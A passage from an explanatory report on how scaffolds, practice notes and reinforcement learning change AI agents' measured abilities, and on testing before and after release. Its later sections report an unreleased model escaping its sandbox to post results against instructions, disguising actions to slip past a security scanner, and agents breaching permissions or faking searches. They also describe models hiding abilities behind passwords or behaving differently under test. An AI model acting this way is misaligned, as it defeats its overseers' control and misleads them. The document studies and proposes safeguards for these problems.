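The model did better at the lowest effort setting with its private reasoning preserved than at the highest setting without it, and it was usually cheaper to run. This is stronger evidence than the Schema result because the games were hidden and the adapter contains no strategy for playing them. It also supports OpenAI's earlier explanation for Sol's low scores, with tests that ARC Prize ran itself.

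The gap has persisted in newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra officially scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the Standard scaffold. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard scaffold with 81.2%.

Comparisons of models can therefore mislead when they mix scaffolds. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, with one score per model and no scaffold named. It listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, a score from the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports widely compared that score with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, as though both came from the same test. GPT-6 Astra's best score in the Standard scaffold was 62.7%, still far higher than GPT-5.6's.

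A third set of scores, on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, comes from outside developers. For ARC-AGI-3, developers report their own results on public games, which they can see in advance. ARC Prize showed how little such a score can mean by releasing a scaffold that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

### Scaffolds that made no difference

By contrast, three models did no better with a more elaborate scaffold than with a basic one on the 20 hardest games in *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink et al., 2026), a set of 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. The more elaborate scaffolds were Kimi Code for Kimi K3, PRO-LONG for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Prime Agent for Claude Opus 5. Prime Agent had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

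The basic scaffold for DiG-bench already kept models' reasoning between moves where the provider allowed it. Most games also fitted within the context window, so agents could usually see everything that had happened. The elaborate scaffolds therefore had less to add than in ARC-AGI-3, where the basic scaffold deleted the reasoning. But most models played each game only once, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

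Schema improved results on the 21 public DiG-bench games. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 games in Schema and 11 in the basic scaffold. It won 20 and 16 at high effort, and 21 and 19 at maximum effort. The advantage shrank from eight games to two as the model reasoned more. Extra structure seems to partly substitute for reasoning, at least in games short enough for a model to remember.

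Battleday and colleagues also tried supplying a description of the rules, without strategies or sequences of moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without the description and 69 with it, and it almost stopped using the games' sandbox for experiments once it had the rules. For this model, nearly all the difficulty was in discovering the rules, and a few sentences from someone who knew them could make that discovery unnecessary.

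On software tasks, improving an existing scaffold can also yield little. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a study that repeatedly revised a scaffold for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and kept the versions that did best on a validation set. The average gain on held-out tasks was small. In the same study, a scaffold that adapted during each ARC-AGI-3 game improved substantially. The gain may have been smaller on Terminal-Bench because models already know how a command line works, so a scaffold has less to help them discover. Developers have also spent years refining coding scaffolds since SWE-agent, which leaves fewer easy improvements.

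### Models that revise their own scaffolds

If a model could do the engineer's work, there would be little difference between supplying a scaffold and letting the model practise. Lehmann and Vahdati tested how well current models do this work. A model first used OpenCode to write its own ARC-AGI-3 scaffold. The researchers then ran the scaffold on five development games and gave the model its code, scores, costs and a record of play. The model could change any part of the scaffold or leave it as it was. After a second round of games and revision, the researchers compared all three versions on those five games and on 20 others for which the model had received no feedback. All 25 games were public.

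They ran the whole process 27 times, with three independent runs for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. The first scaffolds averaged 26.13% on the development games and 24.54% on the held-out ones, so the two sets were about equally hard. After two revisions, the average rose by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the held-out ones. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average gain could be zero or a useful improvement.

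Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between the two gains the adaptation gap:

8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62 points.

Its interval, from 1.78 to 9.77, excludes zero. An evaluator who looked only at the five development games would have judged the models three times as good at improving their scaffolds as they were.

The small average also combines large gains with large losses. Nine of the 27 scaffolds gained at least five points on the held-out games, and three lost at least five. Repeated tests confirmed one gain of about 31 points and one loss of about 17. The models never kept an earlier version, even when a revision had made the scaffold worse. Deploying whichever version scored best on the development games would have produced an average held-out gain of 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68.

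These revisions count as practice because the model's own experience led to them and its weights stayed frozen. Yet the gains were much smaller than those of the chess agents, which revised their files over 20 rounds. In the best cases, the chess agents' held-out scores rose by more than 35 points. The chess agents practised the same game they were tested on, while these models had only two revisions and had to learn something from five games that would help with 20 different ones. Lehmann and Vahdati cite another system, RRSI, whose improvements did transfer after 20 to 40 rounds, with explicit rules about which changes to propose and accept.

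### Separating the engineer's share from the agent's

An improvement supplied to an agent works from the first attempt because somebody else has already done the learning. For the robot-arm cursor, the researchers did that learning when they compared visual aids. Tycho's builders likewise used feedback from development games to choose changes to their scaffold. Practice takes the agent's own time, but it can continue after release on interfaces no engineer has studied.

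What matters for interpreting a gain is how much the engineer's contribution left for the agent to find out.

| What the engineer supplied | What the agent still had to learn by acting |
|---|---|
| Recorded human moves in ARC-AGI-3 | Nothing |
| The rules of a DiG-bench game | At most, how to use them |
| Schema's tools for testing rules and planning | The rules and goal of each game |
| Reasoning preserved between moves | The rules, the goal and a way of investigating them |

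A scaffold that only preserves memory is the engineers' work, but the agent gains nothing from it until it has experience worth remembering. That experience is wasted if the agent can't remember it. The 25 points that Sol gained from OpenAI's changes therefore came partly from the scaffold and partly from Sol's experience, and the share due to each can't be calculated from the two final scores alone.

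An experimenter could separate the effects by testing two scaffolds, A and B, both before and after practice. In the earlier notation, the immediate benefit of switching from A to B is

S(model, B, 0) − S(model, A, 0),

and the extra amount that B allows the agent to learn is

[S(model, B, n) − S(model, B, 0)] − [S(model, A, n) − S(model, A, 0)].

A cursor should mainly improve an AI's initial performance, while a better memory should mainly increase how much it improves with practice. Comparisons of scaffolds, including those on ARC-AGI-3, usually give each scaffold a single score that combines the two effects. Li and colleagues came closer to separating them with the text games of Learn2Play Bench, where they measured learning gains separately and found that these also depended on the scaffold.

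*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that closely combines scaffolding with practice. It runs a compressed open-source model on a single graphics card, without internet access. The agents test ideas about a game with short bursts of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. An engineer designed this routine, but the contents of the files come from play. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC Prize competition. Frieder attributes its performance to many design and training choices together, so the score doesn't measure how much the files contributed.

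The clearest example of a scaffold changing how an agent learns over time comes from MazeBench, a three-dimensional puzzle world with 256 rooms and 100 gems. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra there in two scaffolds, Schema and Codex. After 10,000 actions, each agent had visited 95 rooms, so a test that ended there would have shown no difference on that measure. Over the next 10,000 actions, the agent in Schema reached 38 new rooms and collected 13 more gems, while the agent in Codex reached 18 rooms and collected five. There was only one run in each scaffold, so some of the gap could be luck.

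Records of the Schema run show that after about 2,600 actions, the agent learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends, and it put this rule in its program. Roughly 25,000 actions later, it entered a different room with a new ice maze. By then the scaffold had summarised the agent's context at least 20 times, but the rule was still in the program. The agent added the room's layout, searched for a path and reached the gem in 38 moves. The program correctly predicted the result of every move.

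## Telling a learned ability from one already present

The agent that wrote down how ice works in MazeBench had probably encountered the idea in training, since many video games have slippery floors and models train on a lot of writing about games. But it could not have known that this maze followed the same rule until it stepped on the ice. Its later success drew on both old knowledge and new information, as most gains from practice probably do.

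If practice mainly brings out abilities that a model already has, a good prompt or a short round of fine-tuning should reveal them before release. But some information can be learned only by using the interface. If practice supplies that, an evaluator has to let the agent practise or get the information from someone who has already practised with it.

### The case that the ability was already there

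The best evidence that an ability was already present is how few parameters may need to change to improve a model. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues fine-tuned models by changing only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Because so few parameters can store very little information, most of the ability must already have been in the rest of the weights.

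Models can improve without any outside information. In *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for test questions that a model was unsure about. For each one, the model wrote a similar question and answer, trained briefly on that example and then tried the original question. Accuracy on four tool-use benchmarks rose by an average of 5.48 percentage points. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute such gains to knowledge the model already had but had not shown.

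On this view, an agent's notes are mostly reminders. A capable model already knows to check its grip before lifting something, and an evaluator could have put that advice in the prompt.

### The case that acting supplied something new

Some information is not in a model's weights. If a designer randomly assigns a new game's actions to buttons, no prompt can extract the assignment from a model trained before the game existed.

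In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with a search tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the director's name and then look up that person. If it may search only once per attempt, it can't use the first result to choose a second search, however many attempts it gets, so it has to guess or rely on memory.

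Experience can also help when the information is already in writing. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agents could search about 700 policy documents, but one using Mistral Large without memory failed 84 of the tasks on all four tries. When the agent could keep notes and was told only whether each try had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the original. When it also received the correct actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the original, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks at least once.

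The second result is weaker evidence of learning because the agent was retrying tasks after seeing the answers. Even the first could partly reflect notes that apply to only one task. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. Despite these limitations, the agent clearly needed more than access to the documents.

### Measuring how much a model had to learn

A hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same first-attempt score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore measure how much useful information a model absorbs during training. They define excess description length as

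EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*).

The sum covers n training examples, each with a question xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. The loss ℓ is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the correct answer just before it trained on that example, so a more surprising answer adds more bits. θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights at that point, and L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing at yes-or-no questions, for a loss of 1 bit per question. Both train on 100 questions and finish with a loss of 0.1 bits per question. Model A reaches that loss after five questions, so its EDL is 5 + 95 × 0.1 − 100 × 0.1 = 4.5 bits. Model B needs 60 questions, so its EDL is 60 + 40 × 0.1 − 100 × 0.1 = 54 bits. The two models had equal scores before training and equal scores after it, but A probably had the ability already and only needed to learn what the questions required.

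*Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to real models, found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked much of a model's best performance.

A small amount of information can be impossible to guess. An agent might know everything about running a chemical plant except which of two levers opens a valve. Learning that one bit could take it from useless to expert. Nearly all of the ability was already present, but an evaluator with no access to the plant could not have supplied the missing bit.

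Evaluators can sometimes bring out an ability a model already has without the information that normally unlocks it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt worked reasonably well. But fine-tuning can't teach a model a fact about a new interface, such as which lever opens a valve, unless the training examples contain that fact.

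### Five tests

Five tests can help to separate the two readings, although each leaves some doubt.

The first is to invent rules that no training text contains, as in the game where stealing a lunch leads to promotion. The agent then has to learn the rules, but it may already have the skills it uses to exploit them. In another of Li and colleagues' games, an agent using Claude Opus 5 knew which rooms were safe for which guests, but filled them so carelessly that a later guest had nowhere to stay. In the next game it saved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. It had learned the room rules by playing, but it could presumably already plan ahead before it saw the game.

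A second test gives the agent a new instance of the task with the same rules. Some of Li and colleagues' agents had memorised the position of a successful menu choice and kept choosing that position after the menu changed. Passing this test rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the ability is new, because an existing ability brought out by practice would also transfer.

An experimenter can remove the notes a model wrote during practice to test whether its improvement depended on them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this works only if the model, prompt, tasks, token budget, scaffold and scoring all stay the same. A fall to the starting score would show that the notes mattered, but they could contain new facts or just good reminders of what the model already knew. To tell which, the experimenter could have the model write notes without practising and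 see whether they help as much.

Researchers can also give the notes to an agent that has never practised. If it improves at once, the gain came from something that can be written down. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that notes developed with a mid-sized model raised Claude Opus 5's score on simulated retail service by 15.6 points. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents benefited from notes written by other models, but more from their own. Perhaps some of an agent's notes correct its own habits and so would be less useful to a different model.

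The fifth test measures how little information the model needs to show the ability. When a model's weights can change, researchers can count training examples, trained parameters or bits of EDL. For an agent with frozen weights, the nearest equivalents are the number of practice attempts and the length of the notes.

### One robot agent in all five tests

In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot by choosing where its hands should go. The model practised each task up to 15 times, rewriting a file of lessons after every attempt. The researchers then froze the file and tested the model on 510 new scenes.

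| Tasks | Success without practice notes | Success with practice notes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.7% | 81.7% |
| High-precision | 11.3% | 82.5% |
| Long | 27.3% | 76.3% |

The experiment doesn't meet the condition of using invented rules. Its tasks included inserting a peg and collecting coffee beans, and the model surely knew roughly how to do both. It is less likely to have known how this particular robot would miss its target.

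The gain carried over to scenes the model had not practised in. However, 7 of the 26 tasks kept the same layout throughout, so remembering positions could have helped the model on those. On a second set of robot tasks, the model practised on 15 layouts per task and then succeeded 69.6% of the time across 50 test layouts per task.

The first column of the table gives the result of removing the practice notes. With or without them, the model had a short description of each task, which it had written after reviewing a demonstration, so the difference in results comes from the notes, not the demonstration.

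**A fresh agent.** Weaker models improved when they read GPT-6 Astra's notes, without any practice of their own.

The model needed at most 15 attempts per task and 32 kilobytes of notes, or roughly 5,000 words. That is little practice, but the notes can hold far more information than the few bits that sometimes unlock a hidden ability. Shortening the notes until performance dropped would give a better estimate of how much information the model needed.

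The results show that the model improved with practice and that other models could benefit from its notes, but not how much of the improvement came from new information. The model could already complete nearly half the tasks, so it had much of the necessary skill, and the notes probably added corrections specific to the robot and the tasks. A test before practice would have badly underestimated its ability to do high-precision work, but an evaluator with the same simulator could have found that ability in 15 attempts per task.

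### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have had the same argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises during training and its weights change. Much of the debate concerns training that rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is right. One side thinks this teaches new abilities, and the other thinks it sharpens existing ones by making good answers more frequent.

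The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers average pass@k over many problems. A high pass@1 means the model is reliable, while a high pass@k at large k means it can solve many problems at least occasionally. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training then raises its chance on one problem to 90% and lowers its chance on the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

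Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. These successes don't seem to be lucky guesses, because when the researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in another benchmark, they found sound reasoning for 24. A smaller experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same trade-off. Training raised the success rate with one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered the rate with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

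Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that such a trade-off is unavoidable under certain assumptions. In Liu's model, training changes how often a system uses each of a fixed set of strategies:

new weight of strategy j ∝ old weight × exp(τ fⱼ),

where fⱼ is the strategy's average success rate and τ is the amount of training. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, using one more often means solving another's problems less often. The proof helps to explain Yue and colleagues' curves, but it can't settle whether training creates new strategies, because the fixed set rules that out from the start.

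Other experiments suggest that training can build new abilities by combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model made-up ways of transforming strings of text. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply these transformations in sequence, including in combinations it had not seen. Training it to predict the next word of the same data did not teach it to do this. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a model whose original training data was fully known. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts.

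A model that improves at separate skills doesn't always get better at combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate mathematical skills but no improvement on problems that combine greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

The type of reward may matter too. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from a reward given only for success. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that learning changed radically when a model was also rewarded for getting closer to a target.

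The newest experiments involve agents that act over several turns. Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer questions with a search tool, and gave it 64 attempts at each question. On 100 questions that required one search to build on another, the trained model solved five that the original never solved and failed one that the original had solved. This is weak evidence, because the trained model also gained three mathematics problems and lost three, even though its training had not covered mathematics. The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. A second copy of the model, trained on expert recordings of the same training questions, missed nine questions that the reinforcement-trained model solved and solved only one that the reinforcement-trained model missed.

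Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts grew. Yet they did not choose better individual actions overall. In a coding task, the trained agents chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, this share rose to 67.3%, and the trained agents went on to succeed 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the originals. The trained agents' advantage shrank or disappeared when agents had few turns, presumably because they had less time to recover.

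Zhu and colleagues also found that the original model assigned a fairly high probability to each of the trained agent's actions, but a much lower one to the complete sequence. Training can take a model from almost never completing a task to completing it fairly often just by making each step more reliable. For example, if a task takes 20 correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time.

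Both sides are partly right. On problems that need a single answer, training often strengthens abilities that repeated attempts would also reveal, but on long tasks, making many small steps more reliable can produce an ability that no evaluator would find through repeated attempts alone. Notes might have a similar effect on an agent with frozen weights if they make each step more reliable, but these experiments changed the weights, so they don't test this directly.

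### Where the comparison with people fails

Someone who masters the Third Thumb can give advice, but the next user still has to practise. An agent's notes can go to every other instance at once, so one lucky discovery can improve them all. This raises the risk that evaluators will miss an ability. Yao and colleagues' transfer result suggests that notes from a strong new model could also improve weaker models that evaluators tested months earlier.

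Manuals reduce the risk when evaluators have them, because an agent can read a long document in seconds and skip some of the practice, but not all of it. Tablan and colleagues report that the best models solved only about 40% of the bank tasks when they had the key documents in their prompts.

Training data also lowers the risk for common interfaces. A model has read about thousands of programs and devices, so its first attempt may already be close to its best. Claude Opus 5 scored near 90% on a set of airline-service tasks without notes and gained only about a point with them. However, a good first score on a familiar interface doesn't show how well the model will do on an unfamiliar one.

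Frozen weights also lower the risk. The monkeys that practised for a week developed new patterns of brain activity, but a frozen model can't change how it processes an image or a command. It has to work from the notes that fit in its context, so it shouldn't be able to gain abilities that need slow internal change. An agent can partly get around this limit by writing programs or training a smaller network.

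## What evaluations before release test, and what has been seen afterwards

AI companies usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI research. In some of these tests the model had several attempts, and in one it could work for more than a day. But OpenAI describes no test of dangerous abilities in which the model practised on one set of tasks, kept what it had learned and then tried new ones.

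### How much practice the tests allow

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Attempts | Time, tokens and tools |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attack a browser's JavaScript engine through 41 known flaws | Five, with results pooled | Source code, the official fix and debugging tools |
| SRE-Bench: work out how 262 compiled programs function | One, or the best of four independent attempts | No source code |
| ExploitGym: attack software through 869 known flaws | Not stated | A cap on tokens, no time limit and no internet |
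| PostTrainBench Lite: improve a small language model | Not stated | Five hours, one graphics card and the internet |
| MLE-Bench Revised: solve 72 machine-learning problems | Up to three scored submissions per problem | Competition data and computing resources |
| Expert-supervised attack on a browser | One continuing effort | 29 hours, then 12 more, with web access and up to 64 helper agents |

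Several of these tests count the best result from repeated attempts. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of the five attempts takes control of the program. In separate tests run by the security company Irregular, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once but succeeded on only 59% of attempts on average. Neither the best result nor the average success rate shows whether practice on earlier attempts helped with later ones.

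MLE-Bench Revised comes closer to testing the effect of practice, because the model sees its score after each submission and can improve its solution. But the problem stays the same, as in the professional tasks where agents could revise a failed assignment once. A better third submission doesn't show that the model would do better on the next problem.

One biology test reveals new evidence in stages. Bacteria and the viruses that infect them evolved together in a laboratory for 30 days. At each checkpoint, the model was given the results so far and had to predict which mutations would appear next. The model could learn from these results but couldn't choose experiments, so it was more like the passive Atari agent than the one that played.

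The browser test shows that the time allowed for an attempt can change the result. Experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. It first broke into the browser after 29 hours, so it would have failed under a one-day limit. The experts then found that the browser version they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra may have been faster the second time because of what it had learned, or because adapting an attack is easier than inventing one. Testing a fresh copy of Astra on the public version would have helped to separate these explanations.

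Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and solved 99.2% of the SRE-Bench programs within four attempts, so extra practice could hardly have changed those results. It had much more room to improve on a version of ExploitBench limited to flaws disclosed after its training data ended, where it succeeded 31.5% of the time. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability.

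### When a company has to test again

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in 2025, commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation, with tools and scaffolds like those they expect people to use. They must also include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, and update their report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for instance through access to new tools. The chapter doesn't specify how much practice an agent should get.

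Anthropic's rules focus on new models. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the version of Anthropic's safety policy adopted in February 2026 relies less on fixed capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. When a new model is much stronger than earlier ones, the company must also explain how that changes its last published risk assessment. An old model with a year of accumulated notes would not be a new model, although it might be considerably more capable at a particular job.

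Comparisons between models can also reduce the amount of new testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts its risk assessment from the judgement that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This reasoning is sound if the model that is stronger at first contact is also stronger after practice. In the chess experiment, Fable 5 began ahead of Opus 5 and stayed ahead. But in Anthropic's robotics study, older and newer Claude models that did about equally well on their first attempts got different results once they could retry, so a comparison at first contact may not predict how models will compare after practice.

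Developers don't always run a full set of new tests on a new scaffold either. In late September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work and can delegate to other agents. OpenAI reran many of its behavioural tests in the new scaffold, with simulated deadlines of up to a year. It referred readers back to the results for Astra itself for cyber and biological abilities.

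This makes little difference to Astra's classification for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had already placed it in the highest category, Critical. In biology, however, Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional Critical threshold on all four current tests for that level. It came closest on a test that involves predicting whether variants of a virus shell will assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. It is not yet known whether a persistent agent with new tools would do better, and the earlier tests can't show this.

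The tests of behaviour show that a longer sequence of work can change the result. In one test, a dot completed an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, while its permissions sometimes changed along the way. Reviewers found moderate breaches of those permissions in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten, but no severe breaches. The dot was getting worse at respecting limits, which isn't a gain from practice, but a test with only one task would have missed the change.

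### A long-running model inside OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the best-documented surprise, which came during internal use of an unreleased model. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. When a small number of staff began to use it under monitoring, it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not shown. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

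In one case, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible for a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate during training. Its instructions were to report the result only on Slack, but it followed the competition's instructions to submit results on GitHub. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access and posted its result publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

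In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner, and wrote openly in its reasoning that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve.

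The sandbox escape is good evidence that short tests can miss what a persistent model does, but much weaker evidence that a model needs long practice to do it. The model did learn something about the sandbox during that hour, but this was apparently its first long encounter with the problem, and OpenAI reports no earlier score for comparison. The main change from earlier models was that this one kept trying. An evaluation that gave it the same task, the same restrictions and an hour to work might have found the weakness without any earlier practice.

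The later improvement came from training and a new monitor, so it wasn't due to practice either. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where things had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

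OpenAI quickly withdrew the competition entry, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, and the best of them needed 2,890 training steps. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same competition. Opus 4.7 had read the OpenAI model's entry and used its discoveries. Part of Opus 4.7's result in the evaluation therefore came from another company's model, whose discovery had been public for only a short time.

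Neither this account nor the Astra system card describes a clear case of a released agent gaining a dangerous ability through practice. This is limited reassurance, because recognising such a case would require measuring how much practice improves the agent's performance on held-out tasks. The reports on these systems describe incidents and new safeguards but include no such measurement.

### Tests that expire

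In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez considers systems whose weights change while people use them. The example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and they usually turn out to have a good reason for asking, so it gradually refuses less. It may also learn what tests look like and behave more carefully during them. Its original test results can therefore go out of date without anyone attacking it.

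Barez suggests four responses. Companies could log what a system learns from its users. They could separate the parts that carry safety behaviour from the parts that learn, or give regulators a continuous view of how the system behaves. They could also set a drift bound, which is a limit on how far a system may move from the version that evaluators tested. If d measures the distance between two versions, the rule would be to test again when

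d(version now, version tested) > limit.

Choosing d is the hard part, because a tiny change in the weights could matter a great deal if it affected an important behaviour, while a large change might only improve code formatting. Measuring distance by test scores avoids this problem, but the company would then have to run the tests to decide whether they are needed. Barez hopes that researchers will eventually be able to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind a refusal are still there, but acknowledges that nobody can yet do this for a system that keeps learning.

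Memory is outside the essay's main concern because a person can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Being able to delete the document is an advantage for today's agents, but only if somebody reads the files and recognises the problem, and no other copies exist. The speedrun entry shows how quickly other copies can appear.

### Practice sandboxes and forecasts

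Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing a system as it learns over many sessions in a sandbox. An evaluator could write the inputs, simulated users could respond to the system as real ones might, or the system could choose its own next step. At regular intervals, the sandbox would switch off learning, test the system's abilities and behaviour, and then switch learning back on. Switching it off also addresses Barez's worry that a system under continuous evaluation will learn from the tests.

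The sandbox runs would then provide training data for a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system will change. Each example would pair the system's state and upcoming experiences with the abilities evaluators measured afterwards. Trained on enough examples, the monitor could warn a company that an agent was likely to cross a threshold within, say, its next 50 sessions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles. The first is sensitivity to small differences, familiar from weather forecasting. In a chaotic system, a small difference δ₀ between two starting states grows roughly as

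δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which the states move apart. If a forecast is useful only while the difference stays below Δ, it lasts for about

t* = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose two agents' abilities differ by a tenth of a point and the gap doubles every session. If a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 10 points, it lasts less than seven sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend that by only three or four sessions.

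Nobody has shown that small differences between agents that keep notes grow into large differences in behaviour. When models revised their own scaffolds for puzzle games, some did much better on new games and others did much worse, but such variation can have many causes. One pair of nearly identical agents that came to behave very differently would be enough to demonstrate this sensitivity, while ruling it out would require evidence about every state an agent could reach.

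The second obstacle is that practice can lead to several different end states, which the theory of dynamical systems calls attractors. Something like this may have happened in the gem-making game, where an agent stopped improving after its notes ruled out combinations it had never tried. Another agent that had not written the rule could have kept exploring. If a fraction q of practice runs would end in a dangerous state, the chance of missing it in k independent runs is

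(1 − q)ᵏ.

If q, the chance that a run shows the capability, is 5%, ten runs will miss it 60% of the time. An evaluator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An attacker could need fewer runs, because they can steer an agent towards the state they want.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend designing systems that are easier to evaluate. A learning rule could make small differences shrink over time, or the system could stop accumulating experience when forecasts become unreliable. A circuit breaker could pause or undo learning when a monitor can no longer track the system. For an agent with frozen weights, undoing the learning can be as simple as restoring earlier files, if the company has kept them.

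### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a model will behave badly after release. The method starts with real conversations between users and an older model. OpenAI cuts each one off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and those rates are the forecast. After release, the same graders measure the actual rates.

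The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. In 12 of the 13 comparable cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts gave the right direction in 7. Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, although it usually did better for the behaviours that changed most.

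Williams and colleagues made their worst forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to changes in what people asked.

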